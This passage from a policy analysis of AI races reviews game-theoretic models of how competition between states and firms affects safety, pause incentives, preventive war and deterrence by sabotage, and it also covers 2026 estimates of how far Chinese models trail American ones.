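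In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which matters less as a quantity they call decisiveness rises. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 2, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness rises. When decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to give up safety for a small advantage, because luck will probably cancel it.

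Luck also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge adds danger only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, luck matters more, and the knowledge makes the race safer. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close have little to gain from cutting corners because so much depends on luck.

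The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States had begun to spend heavily and keep its results secret. If AI follows the same course, the most dangerous part of the race would come when the remaining steps look clear.

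Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the "missile gap" shows what a mistaken belief about the lead can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up if it thought itself far behind. The US Air Force privately believed him and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. This is a better example of a hurried build-up than of neglected safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their handful of historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

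The model also covers the case where the loser's carelessness matters, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Two states that each deploy powerful AI systems during the race would be in this position. Each has less reason to be careful, since its precautions put only itself at a disadvantage but make both states safer. In the version where neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, with enmity of 0.9 and both states' carelessness counting equally, the safety level can fall by as much as 45%.

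### Followers that give up and followers that leapfrog

A follower in these models cannot leave the race, but economists have studied when a competitor in a patent race would quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that under some conditions even a tiny head start makes a competitor quit.

In their example, a patent would repay one firm's research costs, but two firms that both raced to the end would lose money on average. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. Neither firm can speed up, so the one that started first will always have more experience. It will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even with a competitor, and after that it will never quit. The follower can foresee that it will eventually have to quit, so its sensible choice is to drop out at once, even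 if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The research may have stages, so a firm with less experience can make a preliminary discovery first and jump ahead. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and a follower drops out only when far enough behind.

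In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that both firms in a race try harder as the gap between them narrows, but that the leader tries harder than the follower.

States may be harder to discourage than firms. The loser of a patent race gains little from its work, but the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb even though the United States already had one. A state that can match transformative AI a few years late may also think that worth the effort. Secrecy gives it another reason to continue, because a leader that cannot see the follower's effort may not react in time. A new training method that made the leader's experience less valuable would also give the follower a chance to overtake the leader.

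### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. A state that expected uncontrolled AI to kill its own population would probably disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse than losing, and examines when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

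Each state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, or pauses. Pausing costs it 0.15 of capability but removes the danger. A pausing state can still win, so in practice the choice is between a fast, risky programme and a slow, safe one. The leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−D/σ)),

where D is the lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance. With σ = 0.2 it gives 73%. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance in the first case rises from 12% to 38%.

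The states' choices also depend on two more quantities. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing the race without a catastrophe is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything, as it would with a decisive strategic advantage. The cost of losing control, C, is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. The table below applies the formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

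| Cost of losing control (C) | Two level states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can make a pause easier or harder to agree on, depending on C. When C is 5, evenly matched states might pause, but they might also race because neither trusts the other. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower would then do best by pausing too. When C is 2, evenly matched states could still agree to pause, but a follower that is 0.2 behind would not. It would probably lose if both were careful, so it has less to lose by racing, and the leader's caution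 gives it a better chance of winning.

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If W falls to 0.7, level states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold by about as much, and it also lowers the threshold for pausing without needing trust from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk themselves, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The model depends on how the two governments judge the danger, and opinion polls are weak evidence of that.

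### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

A developer may hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as wanting the benefits of AI sooner. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons from competition. The paper models three competing AI companies in one country, but the same logic applies to states.

Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives it more time to learn about safety, but may cost it the lead. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. In the main example a racing company accepts the month only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of hazard. That figure has three parts:

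- 0.25 points because the company prefers to have its rewards sooner.
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates and leaves the rest to its competitors.
- 7.5 points because arriving sooner improves its chance of taking the prize from them.

If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, only the 0.25 points would remain. The companies would then spend 69 months on a period of development that takes 18 months when they race, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If speed no longer affected who won, but each company still ignored its competitors' share of the hazard, they would take 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%.

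The contest therefore seems to explain most of the hurry, but much of that result comes from how Gan set up the example. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, and then made the contest strong enough to explain that share. The result also depends on the order of removal, since removing the contest first closes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%.

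Companies race harder when a lead improves their odds more. In the main example, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a competitor by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. If a lead mattered half as much, racing companies would take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. With only two racing companies, the probability would be 53%.

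Gan also considers a case where every company publishes its findings at once, so none can get ahead and all slow down to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that level teams abandon all precautions, because their teams can still break the tie by cutting corners. Being level is therefore dangerous only when a little more speed would win the race. Real publication falls short of Gan's ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research private.

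### A race in the laboratory

The analysis so far assumes that states calculate their interests correctly. Another group of models instead assumes that players copy whichever behaviour has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe players move faster but may lose their gains in a setback.

Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is close enough to matter far more than income along the way. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, everyone does better by being unsafe. If it is above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between the two, everyone would be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. When the prize is far away, players care more about their income along the way, and safe behaviour does better. The results therefore depend on how far away the prize is, but the model has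 no variable for how far apart the players are.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported what people did in a similar game. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the analysis covered 338. Each played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner could lose all their earnings from the game, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if they always chose Unsafe.

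Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Going from low to high risk had a small-to-moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

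The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In the most detailed analysis, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. For a participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, so a 50% chance would become 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out what the participant did in the first round. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with participants who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked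 for the effect only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The rules of the game may also explain some of the effect. Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment in each round with almost no risk. A state that is behind in AI has no such protection if a catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people become reckless when their opponents are, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

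### A lead that changes and a prize that may not last

Most of these models take the lead as given. Armstrong and colleagues draw it at random, and Roussel and colleagues fix it in advance. Gan's companies and the participants in the experiment create their own leads by moving faster, but they cannot copy one another. When technology spreads between rivals, part of what the leader gains by racing also goes to its rival. In most of these models, the lead also does not shrink month by month while the leader takes precautions. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model. The game that Fudenberg and Koh published in 2026 is an exception, because its two firms choose how fast to advance as they go.

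The models also end when one state wins. The winner takes the whole prize, and a loser that builds the same technology six months later gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real loser might keep going and build its own superintelligence, which could change both states' choices and add another chance of catastrophe.

Both omissions matter when a rival can catch up quickly, as the rule D/e shows. Suppose again that e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower then gets better at copying, and the lead shrinks to 0.1. If nothing else changed, safety would fall to 0.2. But a follower that can soon match the winner also loses less by coming second, so e should fall as well. If e falls to 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the race is more dangerous than before, but if e falls to 0.2, safety is 0.5 and the race is less dangerous. Faster copying therefore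 makes the leader more careful only if it reduces the follower's loss from coming second by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. That loss depends on what the winner can do before the follower catches up.

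## What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose one state builds transformative AI and its rival matches it six months or two years later. With most technologies, a lead that short would bring little more than some profit and prestige. People who fear losing the AI race think such a lead in AI could permanently settle who holds power.

That outcome would be a decisive strategic advantage. The holder could make its lead permanent without conquering anyone, because it would only have to stop every rival from building the same technology.

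### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom's argument depends on AI that can do AI research. As long as people do most of the research in both states, the leader and the follower advance at roughly similar speeds. Once the leader has an AI as good as its own researchers, it can run thousands of copies while the follower still works at human speed. Those copies can design a better AI, which does the next round of research even faster.

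In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running in 10,000 copies. They do not assume that progress would speed up a millionfold, but note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one.

Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. In the six months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, it remains six months behind, but that lag now equals five years of progress at the old pace.

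| Lag when the leader speeds up | Leader's progress before the follower speeds up, at three times the old pace | The same, at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months' worth | 20 months' worth |
| 6 months | 18 months' worth | 5 years' worth |
| 2 years | 6 years' worth | 20 years' worth |

AI may not speed up every part of the work. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, of which 20 are spent waiting. Progress is then about 3.6 times as fast, so a six-month lag amounts to about 21 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 60. A follower can also close most of the gap at any point by stealing the leader's model weights.

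A lead might become decisive even without a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a world in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. At 30 times the pace, a one-year lead would be like a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo withdrew one of the essay's main arguments as flawed and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

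Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that gradual progress would be enough for dominance, because rivals would see the result coming and could interfere, and improvements would spread across borders before anyone pulled far ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines a slower, economic route, asking whether an early lead could compound until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Its model tracks the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between two economies, and how these gaps feed back on one another. Even a six-month lead could matter this way if it let the leader buy and build more of what it needs for the next AI model.

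### Why a lead may be hard to use

A state that gets good plans from its AI still has to carry them out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the AI is. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and much of what an army or a government does is open-ended.

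James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a similar point about weapons in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An AI might work out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, but the state would still need factories and production lines, and its armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions before they could use the drones. Six months is very little time for that, given that even the Soviet copy of the B-29 took almost two years.

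Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it could destroy an attacker's cities. To escape that threat, the leading state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them. For a first strike, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same time, and the operation would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. A rival facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

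Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger to nuclear deterrence more seriously. They suggest that AI might detect submarines underwater, locate mobile launchers, or invent weapons nobody has yet imagined. Fearon replies that if we credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect anyone, so there is little left to discuss. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a more limited advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader subdues its rivals with cyberattacks or drones and leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Fearon's argument does less to rule that out, though he expects that a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion over its most vital interests.

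The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not dominate the world with it. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, the year in which communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The monopoly ended three months later. A lead in AI could be worth more, because AI may well speed up work on its successors, while atomic bombs did not help physicists build better bombs.

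### Using AI more widely than the leader

A follower may gain more from using slightly older AI widely than the leader gains from having the best. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that industrial revolutions have usually shifted power toward the countries that adopted new technology most widely. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy because its ordinary firms took up machine tools faster and it trained more engineers to use them.

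China has adopted something like this strategy. In August 2025 its government set a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. RAND (2026) describes AI competition as a pentathlon whose events include the race to AGI, adoption across the economy and military use. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might be decisive, but they accept that with AGI the advantage might go to the state that spreads it through its economy rather than the one that develops it first.

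The best model also changes often. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #166*, the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 made OpenAI competitive with Anthropic's best public model for the first time since late 2025. An army would never finish reorganising if it started again with every new model, but once it had learned to work with last year's model, it could switch to a better one fairly easily.

But using AI widely takes many chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. The argument for deployment also depends on slightly older AI being able to do most of what matters. If only the newest models could design a new class of weapon or run AI research by themselves, using older models more widely would not make up for lacking the newest.

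### What the holders of Claude Mythos Preview did with their lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before others had such a model. Although a company held this lead rather than a state, it is the closest thing so far to a test of what a lead of a few months is worth.

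Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

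Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers. By late May it knew of only 75 fixes. Many of the reports were recent, but a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Users also have to install each fix after it is released.

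Disputes over access took up some of the time. In April, thezvi reported that the White House was using Mythos widely while blocking Anthropic's plan to offer it to about 70 more companies. Part of the reason was that officials feared the government would not get enough use of it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The same month, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

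Chinese developers soon had models that found flaws about as well as Mythos. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could match Mythos at finding bugs if researchers gave it extra prompts. In August its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. GLM-5.3 was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Given six hours, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

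Counting from the April announcement, the American lead in finding flaws lasted between two and four months, and the lead in exploiting them lasted longer. That was not enough time for defenders to fix everything. An attacker could have achieved more, because an attack needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders need every user to install every fix. The public record covers the defensive work, but whatever American intelligence agencies did with Mythos is secret. Even a successful cyberattack may bring only a brief advantage. Fearon notes that it would disable a rival's nuclear command system only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

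### Why a state that expects to fall behind might attack

A follower does not know in advance how much the leader will be able to do, and it may decide to act while it still can. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides could usually do better by agreeing to the likely result without it. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to abuse its future power, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

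An invented example shows how the value of a temporary lead depends on how long the rival takes to catch up. Two evenly matched states share something worth 10 points a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 points, and each side loses 10 points in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 40 points to each on average, while sharing equally is worth 50, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose one of the two states is about to build transformative AI and will then be able to take all 10 points a year until the other catches up. The leader would promise to keep sharing if that prevented a war, but the follower has no reason to believe the promise. If the follower waits, it gets nothing until it catches up and 5 points a year afterwards.

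| Follower's catch-up time | Leader's prize (extra points) | Follower's total if it waits | Follower's total if it attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 | 47.5 | 40 |
| 2 years | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 years | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| More than 10 years | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Each year the follower needs to catch up adds 5 points to the leader's prize and takes 5 from the follower. A shorter catch-up time therefore lowers both the prize and the follower's reason to attack, and the follower does better by waiting if it can catch up in less than two years. If war took away 20 points instead of 10, the follower would wait even if catching up took up to four years.

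The leader could also secure peace by making concessions to its rival before building the AI. With a catch-up time of five years, it would have to hand over at least 15 points. It would still end up with 60, compared with 40 from a war. The difficulty is finding something valuable enough that the leader cannot take back later.

A decisive strategic advantage would change this calculation. Suppose the follower expects to catch up in six months but sees some chance that the leader will use that time to make its dominance permanent. In the example, a chance of about 16% is enough to make attacking the better choice. A short catch-up time is reassuring only if the follower is fairly confident that the leader can't do anything irreversible first.

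In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that many governments would currently reason this way. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues think the risk of such a war would grow if a rival's AI were visibly accelerating its own development. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders could face a similar choice in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

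### When the leader has the stronger motive

The leader may also have a reason to attack. If transformative AI gave the leader in the example a 90% chance of winning a war, attacking as soon as it had the AI would be worth 80 points. Waiting would be worth only 52.5 points if the follower needed six months to catch up, but 90 if it needed eight years. A short catch-up time therefore makes the leader more likely to attack, though it makes the follower less likely to. Nuclear weapons should prevent most such attacks, because in the six-month case the leader would gain nothing if retaliation took away more than a further 27.5 points.

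*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, reaches a similar conclusion without a numerical model. They think war is unlikely in all three scenarios they compare, but more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than when a state wants to prevent one. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that an attack is most likely when leaders expect the first state's advantage to last.

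The preventive wars proposed between 1945 and 1949 were also meant to preserve a monopoly on atomic weapons. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy any capacity to make atomic weapons in a country that was not a firm ally. Bertrand Russell, usually close to pacifism, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and to carry out the threat if necessary. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviet Union should be told to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have its cities destroyed.

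The American government did not act on any of this. Its planners doubted that their existing bombs could win a war, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Official forecasts put the first Soviet bomb in 1953, so the deadline also seemed distant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but again held back.

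### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the fear of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and because each state knows this, none would try.

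The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt its training data or weights so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the attacker could openly disrupt the cooling or electricity of the rival's data centres, then bomb them, and in the worst case threaten other targets. States have done some of this before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of the German bomb project, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea.

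Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground could take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They want governments to make the deterrent more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

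Sabotage suits a follower that is close behind. A follower six months behind might catch up by ruining one long training run, while a follower two years behind would have to succeed repeatedly. Timing the sabotage is difficult, however. If the leader is already progressing ten times faster than before, then by the time a follower notices a month late, the leader has made ten months' worth of progress at the old pace.

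Both sides also need to be able to see and reach each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that secret sabotage stops working. States could then enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises behind such threats. The first is that China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expected a milder outcome, its threat to risk a war would be less believable.

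Some critics would rather reduce what a state could lose by coming second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI, whether or not the United States wins the race. A state better able to endure six months of inferiority would have less reason to attack to avoid it.

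### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that an American project would put the country in a dilemma. If China can steal the results, it will keep pace and the United States will gain little. Otherwise, China faces permanent inferiority and may attack.

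They see three ways out, none of them attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres and their electricity use would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but that would require a very close race with no time for safety work.

The argument's main weakness is that it barely allows for outcomes between the extremes. A rival might steal enough to cut its lag from three years to 18 months, which could still leave the leader with a useful advantage without provoking a war. Stolen weights would also be less useful to a state with few chips. China might stay calm for the reasons Rendall and colleagues give, or because it agrees with Fearon that its nuclear weapons would protect it.

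Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

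That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma, the form RAND uses in its own model of the AGI race. When states expect a rival to catch up quickly, racing alone is worth less because the winner's monopoly would be brief, so they need less trust to hold back.

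## How far behind Chinese AI is, and how that is measured

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about one to eight months behind the best American ones. All of them measure the lag as how long ago American developers reached the level Chinese developers have reached now. The analysts mostly agree about what the models can do, but they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into months.

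### How Epoch AI turns test scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the ability of AI models using 37 benchmarks. A simple average of each model's scores would be a poor measure, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The ECI instead uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. This method estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together.

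As scaling01 explains, the method gives each benchmark two numbers. Its difficulty, D, is the capability a model needs to score 50%. Its slope, k, is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model with capability C should then score

1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This gives each model one capability score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

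Epoch AI converts the gap in points to months by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

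For example, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025 scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in late March, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in mid-April. American developers had therefore passed Qwen3's level between those two releases, three to four months before Qwen3 came out. No Chinese model overtook o3 during the rest of the year, so by Christmas the same comparison gave a lag of eight to nine months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly.

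The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3 is 141.9 to 148.4. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. An error of three points in a model's score can therefore change its estimated lag by more than two months.

Epoch AI's 2026 updates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. An earlier version found that open-weight models trailed by three months, or seven points. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI puts the gap at four months, or eight points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, closed models would have needed about seven months to gain eight points, so they had probably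 been improving faster than that.

### From GPT-3 to the reasoning models

OpenAI published GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention, in May 2020. Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, so they give no ECI lag for GPT-3, and how long China took to match it depends on what counts as a match. Huawei announced a slightly larger model, PanGu-α, 11 months after GPT-3. But it took 26 months, until August 2022, for researchers at Tsinghua University to release GLM-130B, which they reported did better than GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests.

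GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to outscore it on the ECI came out in May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest in Epoch AI's record.

China caught up much faster on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts. R1 was better than the small version of o1 available in September, but not as good as the full version released in December. A little over five months after that release, in May 2025, DeepSeek roughly matched the full version with an update to R1.

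| American model | Released | Chinese match | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | April 2021 by size, August 2022 by test results | 11 or 26 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1, small version | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1, full version | December 2024 | May 2025 | 5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 8 months |

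The lag fell sharply between GPT-4 and R1 but did not keep falling. It can also change quickly. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a model almost ten months older, according to Artificial Analysis test scores used in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* R1 came out less than a month later and was 130 days behind on another of the company's scales.

### One model, four different lags

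DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and the estimates of how far it was behind range from two months to eight.

| Tests used | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks, by Britain's AI Security Institute | 5 months |
| Nine tests in five fields, by the US government | About 8 months |

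The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government. Its method resembles the ECI, but assigns each question its own difficulty and weights the five fields equally. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results showed it to be about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead, but it committed to a set of tests before seeing the results.

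Some of CAISI's scores show why the choice of tests matters so much.

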